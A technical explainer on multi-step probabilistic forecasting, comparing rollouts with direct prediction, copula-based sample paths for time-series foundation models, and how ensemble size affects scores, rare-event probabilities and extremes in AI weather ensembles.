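*LeapTS* (2026) derives this bound for λ above 1, where small differences grow. If λ is 1.1, the bound is 16 times the one-step error after ten steps and more than 1,100 times after fifty. In the shop's sales rule, λ is 0.8, so the sum never exceeds 5. The matching bound for direct prediction is the error of the *h*-step model. No formula gives that error, so choosing between the methods requires data.

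Short steps make a rollout sensitive to small errors in the rule, but a small error doesn't always make the forecast diverge. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) overstates the risk when it argues that even a minor parameter bias makes a forecast of 365 daily steps diverge exponentially, while twelve monthly steps limit the damage. The shop's monthly coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to a daily coefficient of 0.9926. If the owner's daily estimate is 0.005 too high, the forecast still returns to the average, but far too slowly, as if the monthly coefficient were 0.93. If the estimate is 0.01 too high, the coefficient passes 1 and the forecast diverges. Sales that start 20 above the average are then forecast to be 51 above it a year later, when the correct figure is about 1.

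With a correct model and plenty of data, the rollout is more efficient than direct prediction because it uses the whole dependence between successive steps. Measurement error can make direct prediction better. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) finds that noise in the process tends to favour a rollout, while noise in the measurements favours direct prediction. If bookkeeping errors cause half the variance in the shop's recorded sales, a one-month rule fitted to those records has a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.8, because the latest figure measures real sales poorly. Applying that rule twice gives a two-month coefficient of 0.16. A two-month rule fitted directly to the same records gives the correct value, 0.32.

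Many models predict the change from one step to the next and then add up the changes. This summing causes some of the error growth in a rollout, separately from feedback. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) compares it with predicting the level directly, using six kinds of neural network on sixteen datasets. By step 336, the error had grown to 14 times its step-1 value when changes were summed, and to 5 times when the level was predicted. In a further test, the networks received the true past at every step, so no predictions were fed back in. Their errors still accumulated as much as in an ordinary rollout, or more. The growth matched that of a random walk, in which independent errors add up. When long runs drift, it therefore helps to check whether the model predicts changes or levels before attributing the drift to feedback.

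Weather forecasts show the limits of both methods. In *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models*, Andrae, Landelius and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a weather map as GenCast does. Two versions rolled the forecast forward in steps of different lengths. Another took the lead time as an input and predicted each moment directly from the starting state. The table gives results for 50-member ensemble forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level in 2018, on a coarse global grid.

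| Method | RMSE at day 5 (°C) | RMSE at day 10 (°C) | Spread divided by error, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout in 6-hour steps | 2.72 | 3.39 | 0.92 |
| Rollout in 24-hour steps | 2.55 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| Direct prediction | 3.06 | 3.68 | 0.71 |

Direct prediction did well at short range but fell behind later. Andrae and colleagues attribute this to the weak relationship between today's weather and the weather a week or more ahead, which leaves the network little to learn from. A rollout in one-hour steps, which they tested with ten members, was much worse than the rollouts in longer steps. So the best choice here was a rollout with few steps, each short enough for the network to learn well.

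### Why a forecast for each month is not enough

Direct prediction usually gives only marginal distributions, as a set of quantiles for each step. Suppose the shop's owner has such a forecast for the next twelve months, and each month's distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The owner wants to know how uncertain the year's total is and how likely it is that some month will exceed 120, the most the stockroom can handle. As with the loan terms, the marginals aren't enough to answer either question.

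| Relationship between the months | Standard deviation of the year's total | Chance that at least one month exceeds 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35 | 24% |
| Correlation of 0.8 between every pair | 108 | 9% |
| Perfect correlation | 120 | 2% |

If the months are independent, the variance of the total is 12 × 100 = 1,200 and the standard deviation is 35. If every pair of months has a correlation of 0.8, each of the 132 ordered pairs adds 80 to the variance, bringing it to 11,760 and the standard deviation to 108. Under the shop's own rule, the correlation fades as the months get further apart, and the standard deviation is 84.

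The two columns move in opposite directions. Someone who assumes independence is overconfident about the total but too worried about the peak, so widening every month's range would correct the forecast of the total but make the forecast of the peak worse. Adding up the monthly 90th percentiles overstates the 90th percentile of the total. They sum to 1,354, but the total's 90th percentile is 1,244 for independent months and 1,339 with correlations of 0.8.

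*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any two or more steps with continuous marginals, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. More accurate marginals therefore would not remove the ambiguity. For example, if the values for two months each have a standard deviation of 10 and always rise and fall together, their total has a standard deviation of 20. If one always rises by as much as the other falls, the total never changes.

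Forecasts of first crossings have the same problem. A common shortcut multiplies together each month's chance of staying below the limit. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this underestimates persistence, because high months tend to follow high months. A forecast of how long sales will stay above the limit goes wrong for the same reason. The owner can instead find the first month above 120 in each path and tabulate the results. The marginals are enough for a range for one month, or for the expected total, which is the sum of the monthly means whatever the correlations, but not for a band that must contain a whole path.

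Many forecasting models provide only a marginal distribution for each time step. Amazon's Chronos produced sampled paths, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles, which made them faster and more accurate at each step.

### Three ways to extend a foundation model's forecast

Chronos is a *time-series foundation model*, a network trained on many series from different fields so that it can forecast a new series without retraining. Such a model often predicts a block of steps in one run, for example 64. A 256-step forecast then takes four runs, and the forecaster has to decide what to add to the history before the second run.

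The simplest method feeds back the median. The network predicts 64 steps, the software appends the 64 medians to the history, and the network predicts the next 64 as though those medians had been observed. This discards the accumulated uncertainty every 64 steps. For a random walk with shocks of standard deviation 1, the spread should be 8 at step 64 and 16 at step 256. With median feedback, the spread drops from 8 at step 64 to 1 at step 65, climbs back to 8 by step 128, and drops to 1 again at step 129.

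Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 branches on quantiles instead (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025). The first run gives nine values for each step, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. The software makes nine copies of the history and extends each with the values of one quantile. Running the network on all nine copies gives 9 × 9 = 81 values for each step of the next block. The software then extends the nine copies with the 10% to 90% quantiles of those 81 values, so the number of copies stays at nine.

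Branching carries only some of the uncertainty across the joins. Nine evenly weighted points between the 10% and 90% quantiles of a bell curve have a standard deviation 23% smaller than the curve's own, so the copies start the next block too close together. Each copy also follows one quantile through a whole block, which real series rarely do. The output is still a set of quantiles for each step, so the owner can't use it to answer questions about totals and peaks.

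The third method, which Datadog's model Toto uses, samples independent paths. For each path, the software draws a random value from the forecast distribution at every step of the block and appends those values to that path's history. It repeats this for each block until it reaches the horizon, without merging the paths. Quantiles can be computed at each step from the values of all the paths.

| Method | Added to the history after each block | Network runs for 256 steps in blocks of 64 |
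|---|---|---|
| Median feedback | The medians | 4 |
| Branching | Nine quantiles, one per copy | 28 |
| 100 trajectories | Random draws, separately for each path | 301 |

Replacing an uncertain input with its median forecast can make a model's ranges miss many more outcomes. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that forecast a target series with the help of another, such as a wind farm's output from wind speed. Each model first predicted both series together, then predicted the target again with its own median forecast of the helper series supplied as if it were known. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the 80% ranges contained fewer outcomes the second time. For Google's TimesFM-3 on the wind data, coverage fell from 72% to 26%. Feeding in 100 sampled paths of wind speed, one at a time, and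 pooling the results restored coverage to 73%. The median had improved the point forecasts on that dataset, so checking only their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing the extended forecasts

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) and compared them with ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. The six datasets covered hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, daily crime reports in New York, and monthly patent numbers. As far as they knew, none of the foundation models had been trained on these data, except Moirai 2.0 and YingLong on the shop sales.

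Their main measure was the *probabilistic calibration error*, which is the average gap, across nine quantiles, between the stated probability and the share of outcomes at or below the quantile. If 16% of outcomes fall at or below the 10% quantile, the gap there is 0.06. The *centered calibration error* shows the direction of the error. For ranges that should contain 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of outcomes, it averages the intended share minus the actual share. A positive value means that too many outcomes fall outside the ranges, so the forecast is overconfident. They also measured the width of the ranges and the accuracy of the median.

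Adler and colleagues used these measures because scores such as the CRPS mix calibration with accuracy. On the glucose data, ARIMA ranked first on a score closely related to the CRPS, although its calibration error was 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the foundation models.

Over 64 steps, the foundation models were generally well calibrated. Their errors were mostly at or below 0.05 and showed no consistent direction, except on the patent data, where they ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 and every model was overconfident. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger errors on most datasets, usually because their forecast ranges were too wide.

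The long test extended the forecasts to 256 steps on the four datasets with enough data. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 needed rollouts, which Adler and colleagues ran with various block lengths, using either branching or 100 trajectories. All the rollouts were overconfident. Shorter blocks increased the overconfidence, especially with branching, whose centered error often exceeded 0.15 for blocks of 16 or 32 steps. In those cases, ranges that should have contained 50% of outcomes on average contained less than 35%. At the same block length, trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching.

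TiRex and YingLong needed no rollout. TiRex treats the future as a stretch of missing data, which it was trained to fill in, and YingLong can predict a very long window in one pass. Both tended to be better calibrated than the rollouts, with no clear over- or underconfidence, and they needed far less computation. The rollout is the likely cause of the difference in calibration, because all five models had similar calibration at 64 steps on most datasets. But TiRex and YingLong are also different networks from the other three, so the rollout may not explain the whole difference.

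Adler and colleagues suggest that rollouts fail because small errors compound and because the draws within a block are independent of each other. A sampled block therefore zigzags more than the real series would, and the network has to continue from a history unlike any it was trained on. Their measures score each step separately, so a model that does well on them may give good monthly ranges and still give the wrong spread for the year.

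### Adding the correlation afterwards

If one run of a network gives good marginals, the forecaster can add the missing dependence separately with a *copula*, a rule for how high and low values at different steps tend to occur together, whatever the marginals are. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a copula with one parameter, ρ, the correlation between successive values in the series' history. The correlation between steps *i* and *j* is ρ<sup>|*i*−*j*|</sup>.

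If ρ = 0.8, the computer first draws a number from a standard bell curve, say 1.0. Since 84% of the curve lies below 1.0, the path takes the 84% quantile of the first month's forecast. The second number is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times a fresh draw. If the fresh draw is −0.5, the second number is 0.5, and the path takes the 69% quantile of the second month's forecast. Repeating this step up to the horizon gives one path, and the forecaster can generate as many more as needed from new draws without running the network again. Because models usually supply only nine quantiles, Baron and colleagues interpolate between them and extend the tails with an exponential curve.

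Baron and colleagues compared the copula method with a rollout that sampled one step at a time, using Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM on four collections of mostly economic and business series. Each method produced ten paths per series. On one collection's daily series, the copula was 3.7 times faster for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM. It also frequently gave a better CRPS, with the largest gains at the longer lead times. The rollouts sometimes departed from a steady trend or suddenly grew exponentially, and the copula paths avoided this because no predicted value went back into the network. The paper assessed the dependence between steps with the *variogram score*, which is based on how closely the sizes of the differences between pairs of steps in the forecast paths match those in the outcome. The copula scored about as well as the rollouts, or better.

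Their longest forecasts had 48 steps, and the copula's single parameter may work less well further out. In a random walk, the forecast errors at steps 1 and 100 have a correlation of 0.1, because the later error includes 99 further shocks. If successive values in a long record had a correlation of 0.995, the copula would give those two steps a correlation of 0.61. The forecaster needs the correlation between forecast errors, which the correlation between past values can overstate.

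Even a rough copula is much better than none. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, kept the forecast values at each step the same and changed only how they joined them into paths. Across 14 tasks and three newer models, a copula like Baron's lowered the variogram score over time by about 20% compared with independent steps, whether the ensemble had 10, 50 or 100 paths. Reusing the order of highs and lows from past stretches of the series lowered it by 18% to 20%. Using one high value of ρ for every series achieved much of the gain, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate ρ precisely. Scores for the path as a whole improved by less than 3%, since these depend mostly on the marginals.

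### Generating whole paths

*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Amazon released in October 2026, generates all the steps of a path together and learns during training how the steps depend on one another. It uses flow matching. Each path starts as random noise, with one number for every future step of every series. The network then moves all the numbers at once in the direction that turns the noise into a plausible future.

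To learn the directions, the network sees a real future *Y* blended with noise *Z*:

$$X_t = (1-t)\,Z + t\,Y$$

At *t* = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real future. The network predicts *Y* − *Z*, the direction from the noise to the future, from the blend, *t* and the history of the series. To make a forecast, the software starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until *t* reaches 1. This took about ten runs of the network per path, so Yao and colleagues trained a second version to imitate the first in one or two runs, and then adjusted it with the CRPS. The smaller PathFM model makes 32 paths in 52 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor.

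They scored whole paths on 94 tasks, using six measures, including the total, the maximum and the time of the first crossing. A score of 0 means a forecast did as well as repeating the last season, and a score of 1 means it was perfect. Each ensemble had 32 paths.

| Forecast | Path score |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, independent steps | 0.475 |
| TimesFM-3, independent steps | 0.492 |
| Chronos-2 with Baron's copula | 0.527 |
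| TimesFM-3 with Baron's copula | 0.545 |
| PathFM (300 million parameters) | 0.546 |

PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 with the copula is not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 has the better marginals. The two differ more on individual measures, with PathFM scoring higher on maxima (0.52 against 0.49) but lower on totals (0.55 against 0.56) and first crossings (0.59 against 0.62). When Yao and colleagues limited both models to 64 past values, too few to estimate ρ reliably, PathFM led 0.43 to 0.40.

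Another test separated the dependence between steps from the marginals. Yao and colleagues took PathFM's own values at each step and joined them into paths in three ways. PathFM's original paths scored 0.552, paths rebuilt with the copula scored 0.532, and paths with independent steps scored 0.467. Most of the benefit comes from having some sensible dependence, and the dependence PathFM learned adds a smaller but statistically significant amount. For someone who already has a good quantile model and a long record, the copula needs fewer resources.

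PathFM is also slightly overconfident. With 512 paths, its 90% ranges contained 86.5% of outcomes. It still needs a rollout to forecast beyond the longest block it can generate, but each path continues from its own sampled history. Yao and colleagues tested this on 135 chaotic systems, using a version trained for the purpose that ran 4,096 steps in blocks of 256. The distance between the simulated and true distributions of states was 0.25 for PathFM, 0.59 for PANDA (a model built for chaotic systems), and 9.7 for a version of Chronos-2 retrained on the same data. A real continuation had a distance of 0.05, much smaller than PathFM's. PANDA and Chronos-2 continued from point forecasts, and in a plotted example their paths lost most of their variation within 256 steps.

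### Keeping long runs from breaking down

Taking longer steps is the most direct remedy because errors can then feed back fewer times. ECMWF's subseasonal model AIFS-SUBS, for example, takes 24-hour steps. Longer steps lose detail, however, and a path with one value a day can miss an afternoon storm.

Andrae and colleagues recovered the detail by combining both methods in one network. It rolls forward in 24-hour steps and predicts the hours in between directly from the start of each day. With values every six hours, the day-10 temperature error was 3.29 °C, close to the 3.25 °C of the plain 24-hour rollout. A ten-day path took 8 seconds, against 32 for the 6-hour rollout, because the computer could calculate the steps within a day at the same time. The network starts them all from the same random noise so that they fit together. But with identical noise, one value in a day determines the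 rest, so they also offer a version in which the noise changes gradually.

Training on rollouts of several steps prepares a network for its own errors, and it improved the scores of DeepMind's FGN. It also makes training take more computation and memory. An eight-step rollout requires eight runs of the network for each example, and the computer normally has to store the intermediate results of all eight to calculate how to adjust the network's weights. The method is harder to apply to diffusion models, where a single step already takes many runs.

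For models that add up predicted changes, *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* proposes multiplying the accumulated total by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. If the factor is 0.99 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the accumulated error levels off at about 7, whereas with plain addition it reaches 18 by step 336. But the factor also shrinks real changes, so a lasting rise in the series would fade from the forecast.

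Some paths will still fail, as a few of FGN's did during development, and the forecaster has to screen for them. If 2% of paths fail, an ensemble of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one failure. If one path is at 10,000 and the other 99 are at 100, the mean rises to 199 but the median stays at 100, so a chart of medians would not show the failed path. The forecaster should check the whole path for faults such as sudden jumps and a gradual loss of variation, because a broken path can pass back through normal values.

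Screening takes little computation, but it can remove real extremes. Rejecting impossible values, such as negative sales, is safe, but dropping everything more than two standard deviations from the mean cuts the spread of a bell curve by 12% and removes the tails, which show the risk of extreme outcomes. The forecaster should choose the rule using hindcasts, before seeing any new outcomes, and record how many paths it rejects at each lead time. If that number rises steeply towards the horizon, the model needs repair, and replacing the rejected paths with new ones would only hide the fault.

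## Deciding how many paths to run

The number of paths needed depends on what is being forecast. A few dozen are enough to forecast the average outcome, but estimating the chance of a rare event can take thousands, and no number of paths removes an error that they all share. ECMWF raised its ensemble from 32 to 50 members in December 1996, and a study published the next year concluded that nobody needed more than 30. Two decades later, Leutbecher asked whether the benefits of going beyond 50 are marginal and concluded that it depends on the score used to evaluate the forecast.

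### How quickly the error falls

Suppose that the *M* members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance *s*². This is the ideal case, in which the outcome behaves like one more member. The squared distance between the outcome and the centre of the distribution is then *s*² on average, and no forecast can avoid that. A single member lies equally far from the centre, which brings its expected squared error to 2*s*². The mean of *M* members has a variance of only *s*²/*M* around the centre, so its expected squared error is

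$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{M} = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)s^2$$

The expected CRPS follows the same law. Let *D* be the average distance between two independent draws. The first term of the CRPS, the distance from the members to the outcome, averages *D*, because the outcome is itself a draw. The second term is half the average distance over all *M*² pairs of members, and *M* of those pairs consist of a member and itself, at distance zero. This gives

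$$D - \frac{M-1}{2M}\,D = \frac{D}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

The table applies both formulas to the shop's monthly sales, far enough ahead that their standard deviation is 10.

| Paths | Squared error and CRPS, compared with an infinite ensemble | RMSE of the mean | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% higher | 14.14 | 11.28 |
| 10 | 10% higher | 10.49 | 6.21 |
| 50 | 2% higher | 10.10 | 5.75 |
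| 1,000 | 0.1% higher | 10.00 | 5.65 |

The first ten paths bring most of the improvement in accuracy. The sampling error of the mean, *s*/√*M*, shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many paths. But it soon becomes small compared with the variation of the outcome itself, so the total error levels off.

Real ensembles follow the law closely. Leutbecher tested it on 92 forecasts from the summer of 2016, each with 200 members. With 50 members, the CRPS was 2% above its estimated value for an infinite ensemble, and with 200 it was 0.5% above, as the formula implies. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) describes a similar test on weather variables with very different distributions, including temperature, rain and humidity. The sampling error of every variable's ensemble mean fell as 1/√*M*, even with fewer than ten members.

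A service that already runs 50 members can improve its CRPS more with a better model than with a larger ensemble. In *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, Leutbecher calculates that going from 50 members to 100 would improve the CRPS by only 1%, and that cutting back to 20 would worsen it by 3%. DeepMind's FGN had a CRPS 6.5% lower than GenCast's with the same number of members.

### Errors that the paths share

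The 1/*M* law assumes independent members. When a forecaster trains *J* networks and runs *K* paths from each, paths from the same network share that network's peculiarities. Let *B* be the variance between networks and *W* the variance between paths of one network. The mean of all *JK* paths then has the variance

$$\frac{B}{J}+\frac{W}{JK}$$

Running more paths per network shrinks the second term but not *B*/*J*. The next table uses *B* = 10 and *W* = 90, so differences between networks account for a tenth of the total variance. The last column gives the number of fully independent paths whose mean would be equally precise.

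| Networks × paths from each | Variance of the mean | Equivalent independent paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 11.4 | 9 |
| 4 × 16 | 3.9 | 26 |
| 29 × 2 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 29 × 256 | 0.36 | 280 |

Under this assumption, 58 paths from 29 networks estimate the mean better than any number of paths from four.

The limit usually tightens as the horizon grows. In the earlier example, uncertainty about the drift accounts for 1% of the variance at the first step and 80% at step 400. If every path uses the same estimate of the drift, the RMSE of the ensemble mean at step 400 cannot fall below 60, however many paths the forecaster runs. The limit is 49 with four randomly drawn values of the drift, and 44.7 with a new value for every path. Drawing a new drift takes almost no computing, but *J* usually stays small with neural networks because each new network has to be trained.

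A standard result from survey sampling helps to divide a computing budget. If training one more network takes as much computing as running *T* paths, the variance of the mean is smallest with

$$K=\sqrt{T\,\frac{W}{B}}$$

paths from each network. When training costs as much as 10,000 paths and *W* is nine times *B*, the best number is 300. At a long lead time, where *W* might be only a quarter of *B*, it drops to 50, and the forecaster should spend the savings on more networks.

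Even a large *J* removes only the errors that differ between networks. Networks with the same design and training data also share faults. In the earlier example of the shop's new competitor, every path ends up 10 too high. The outcome's own variance is 100 and the squared bias adds 100, so even the mean of infinitely many paths has an RMSE of 14.1, the same as a single path from the correct rule.

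### Scores that allow for ensemble size

Forecasters often test a model with only a few members to save computing, but the ordinary CRPS can be misleading for small ensembles. It exceeds the score of an infinite ensemble by *D*/(2*M*), where *D* is the average distance between two members, so a narrower ensemble gets a smaller penalty. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, a four-member ensemble gets its best expected CRPS when its spread is 37% too small, so tuning the spread on four-member tests would produce an overconfident forecast. With 50 members, the best-scoring spread is only 4% too small.

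The *fair CRPS*, which the statistician Chris Ferro proposed, removes this penalty by leaving out the pairs that match a member with itself:

$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j|$$

For the members 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the outcome 5, the average distance to the outcome is still 2 and the distances between members still add up to 40. Dividing 40 by 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 gives 1.67, so the fair score is 2 − 1.67 = 0.33, compared with an ordinary score of 0.75. Averaged over many forecasts, the fair score estimates what an infinite ensemble from the same model would score. Leutbecher found that fair scores from two to eight members predicted well how a change to the model would affect the CRPS of the full 50-member ensemble.

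This correction works only if the members are independent draws from a single distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) specifies. Taking the same number of paths from each trained network breaks this rule. Suppose that one network always predicts 0 and another always predicts 10, and that the two outcomes are equally common. An infinite ensemble, half at 0 and half at 10, has a CRPS of 2.5. An ensemble with one path from each network always contains both values, so its fair CRPS is 0, a perfect score. Two independent draws would match half the time, and the fair score relies on those matches. With 32 paths from each network, the fair score is 2.46, close to the correct 2.5. The plus-and-minus pairs that bred vectors produce also break the rule. The two starting states in each pair are not independent, because they lie on opposite sides of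 the best estimate.

Developers differ on whether to use the fair or the ordinary CRPS. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), an AI weather ensemble with 17 members from each of three networks, uses the fair CRPS. Switching to the ordinary score changes its headline comparisons by at most 0.56 percentage points. Rasp and colleagues use the ordinary CRPS for WeatherNext 3 because its paths come from several training seeds. They add that the ordinary score describes the forecast users receive, whereas the fair score describes a hypothetical infinite ensemble. The choice makes little difference with about 50 members, but it could change which model scores better in a test with four.

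### Rare events

The share of paths in which an event happens estimates its probability *p*, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

The shop's chance of breaching its loan terms was 14%. Estimating that with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,200 paths. An event with a probability of 1% needs fewer paths for the same standard error, but an error that large is useless there because it equals the probability itself. If an event has probability *p*, the chance that none of *M* paths contains it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

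| Paths | Smallest probability above zero that the ensemble can give | Chance that no path contains a 1% event | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90.4% | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2% | 60.5% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1% | 36.6% | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | practically zero | 0.1 points |

Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the shop can spend 1,000 euros on barriers that would prevent 200,000 euros of flood damage. The barriers are worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 0.5%. If the true chance is 1%, a 50-member ensemble shows no flood at all in 60% of cases, and an owner who relies on it leaves the shop unprotected. With 1,000 members, the estimate is at or below 0.5% in only 7% of cases.

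Average scores hide this difference. For a reliable ensemble, the Brier score is also proportional to 1 + 1/*M*, so for a 1% event a 50-member ensemble scores only 2% worse than an infinite one. Nearly all of the score comes from the unpredictability of the event, which no ensemble can reduce. A score for a high quantile is more sensitive to ensemble size. In simulations with a normal distribution, Leutbecher found that the score for the 98th percentile was 7% worse with 50 members than with an infinite ensemble, and 2% worse with 200.

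Forecasters can estimate the sampling error of any quantity by resampling their own ensemble. From 1,000 paths, they draw 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the quantity. They repeat this many times, and the standard deviation of the results is the estimate. If the paths come from several networks, forecasters have to resample the networks as well, or the estimate will leave out *B*/*J*. Resampling can't estimate the sampling error for the probability of an event that none of the paths contains, since every new sample will also give a probability of zero.

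### Where measured scores level off

Fahad and Singh (2026), in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, examined forecasts of weekly rain and temperature up to four weeks ahead. A physics-based model supplies four members, and a neural network uses a summary of them to generate 90. The tests covered 2021 to 2025, years not used to develop the network. Fahad and Singh examined ensemble size in cases with extreme weather, where large ensembles should be needed most. The CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean levelled off at 20 to 30 members, but the score for the 95th percentile was still improving at 90.

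The CRPS and RMSE mostly measure the bulk of the distribution, so they don't show that 30 members are enough. With eight members, the estimated probability of a 5% event has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, and an ensemble needs on the order of 100 members for an event in the top 1% to appear at all.

Over all forecasts, going from four generated members to 90 lowered the CRPS by 13% for rain and 11% for temperature, less than the 19% the 1/*M* law predicts. A likely reason is that the members were too much alike, so averaging removed less error. The spread of the 90-member ensemble was only 0.80 times its error for rain and 0.70 times for temperature. A smaller gain than the law predicts may therefore be a sign that the model's paths have too little spread.

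Forecasts of whole maps may also benefit from large ensembles. In *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), a score computed jointly over many weather stations was still improving at 256 members. Part of the improvement comes from the finite-size penalty, which this score shares with the ordinary CRPS.

Small ensembles also make forecasts look more informative than they are. In *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, Spaeth and Roberts (2026) studied ECMWF forecasts of the average temperature in week four. They divided past temperatures into three equally common ranges and asked how likely the temperature was to fall in the middle one.

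| Members | Probabilities issued in 90% of forecasts | How often the middle range then occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 60% | 27% to 34% |
| 100 | 19% to 41% | 23% to 36% |

The ten-member forecasts varied widely, but mostly by chance. Someone who saw a forecast of 60% should have expected a probability of about 34%. With 100 members, the issued probabilities varied less and the observed frequencies varied more, so the forecasts were more informative. These figures come from only 20 start dates, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

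A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the true probability varies around one third with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Ten members add sampling noise with a standard deviation of 15 points, so only a tenth of the variance in the issued probabilities comes from changes in the true probability. With 100 members, the noise falls to 4.7 points and that share rises to about half. Weaker signals at long lead times therefore take more members to detect. Spaeth and Roberts stress that the model may be faultless, since the same flattening appears in artificial forecasts constructed to be perfectly reliable.

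### Huge Ensembles

*Huge ensembles* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows what thousands of members can add to a weather forecast. The team trained 29 networks, each with 1.1 billion weights, to predict the weather six hours ahead, using data from 1979 to 2016. They compared three network sizes and chose the largest, which gave the most realistic spread and the least blurring. Training one network took 16 hours on 256 graphics processors.

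For each forecast date, the team bred 128 pairs of starting states for every network, which gives 7,424 members in all. Mahesh explains that they chose this number because it takes about 7,000 draws from a bell curve for the most extreme one to lie, on average, four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five would take about a million draws.

They made a 15-day forecast for each of the 92 days from June to August 2023, at the time the hottest summer on record. Each date's forecast took 45 minutes on 256 processors, and the whole summer took 18,432 processor-hours. Training the 29 networks had taken more than six times as many. Storage was a bigger obstacle than computing, because saving just 12 variables filled two petabytes. The starting states depend on a recorded random seed, so other researchers can in principle regenerate individual members instead of copying the archive.

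With so many members, the team could treat the full ensemble as the truth and test how well smaller samples reproduced it. For the average temperature over all land ten days ahead, the table gives the approximate number of members at which estimates stopped being systematically too high or too low.

| Quantity | Members needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 200 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 1,000 |
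| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 7,000 |

Smaller samples put the extreme percentiles too close to the mean. Fitting a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, reduced the last figure to about 3,000 paths.

On ordinary days, the huge ensemble's forecasts were barely better than those of a 58-member version with two members from each network. Its CRPS was less than 5% lower, and the 1/*M* law predicts a gain of 1.7%. The benefit was larger for hot extremes, where a score computed only on that part of the distribution improved by 17%. If 5% of members exceed a heat threshold, a 58-member ensemble has about three members to show how severe the heat might be, while the full ensemble has about 370.

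On August 23, 2023, Kansas City reached 34 °C with humidity that made it feel like 43 °C. In forecasts made ten days earlier, no member of ECMWF's ensemble reached both the observed temperature and the observed humidity, but some members of the huge ensemble did. The huge ensemble's best member also had up to 50% less error than the best member of smaller ensembles, but Mahesh notes that nobody can tell in advance which member will be best.

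*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the same forecasts with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. About 6% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of ECMWF's ensemble, against 0.6% for the 7,424-member ensemble. If an ensemble of *M* members is perfectly reliable, the outcome should fall outside its range with probability 2/(*M* + 1), which is 3.9% for 50 members and 0.03% for 7,424. More members removed most of the misses, but the remaining rate is about 20 times what chance would produce, which suggests that the members share faults.

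Risser and colleagues also tested whether statistics could replace the extra members. At each place, they fitted an extreme value distribution to each member's highest ten-day forecast of the summer in the 58-member ensemble, then used it to estimate the 99.9th percentile. The estimates were on average about 0.25 °C below the full ensemble's value, and up to 4 °C below it in some places. The 95% intervals averaged 2.7 °C wide but contained the full ensemble's value at only 91.7% of places. A similar distribution fitted to ECMWF's ensemble gave clearly lower extremes than the huge ensemble on 30.6% of the land area.

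Part of that last difference comes from the models rather than ensemble size. The highest temperatures in ECMWF's 50 members and in the 58-member AI version differed by more than 2 °C over more than half of the area. When Risser and colleagues subtracted each ensemble's mean, the two distributions became statistically indistinguishable almost everywhere. The models therefore differed in their average temperature but not in how far extremes lie above it. Anyone planning for a fixed temperature, such as the limit of a power cable, should correct for the difference in averages before running thousands of members.

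### WeatherNext Cyclones

WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN for tropical storms that Google DeepMind has put into daily use, produced 50 paths at a time during the 2025 hurricane season and now produces 1,000. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model learned from global weather data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts a storm's track, strength and wind field up to 15 days ahead, and one path takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

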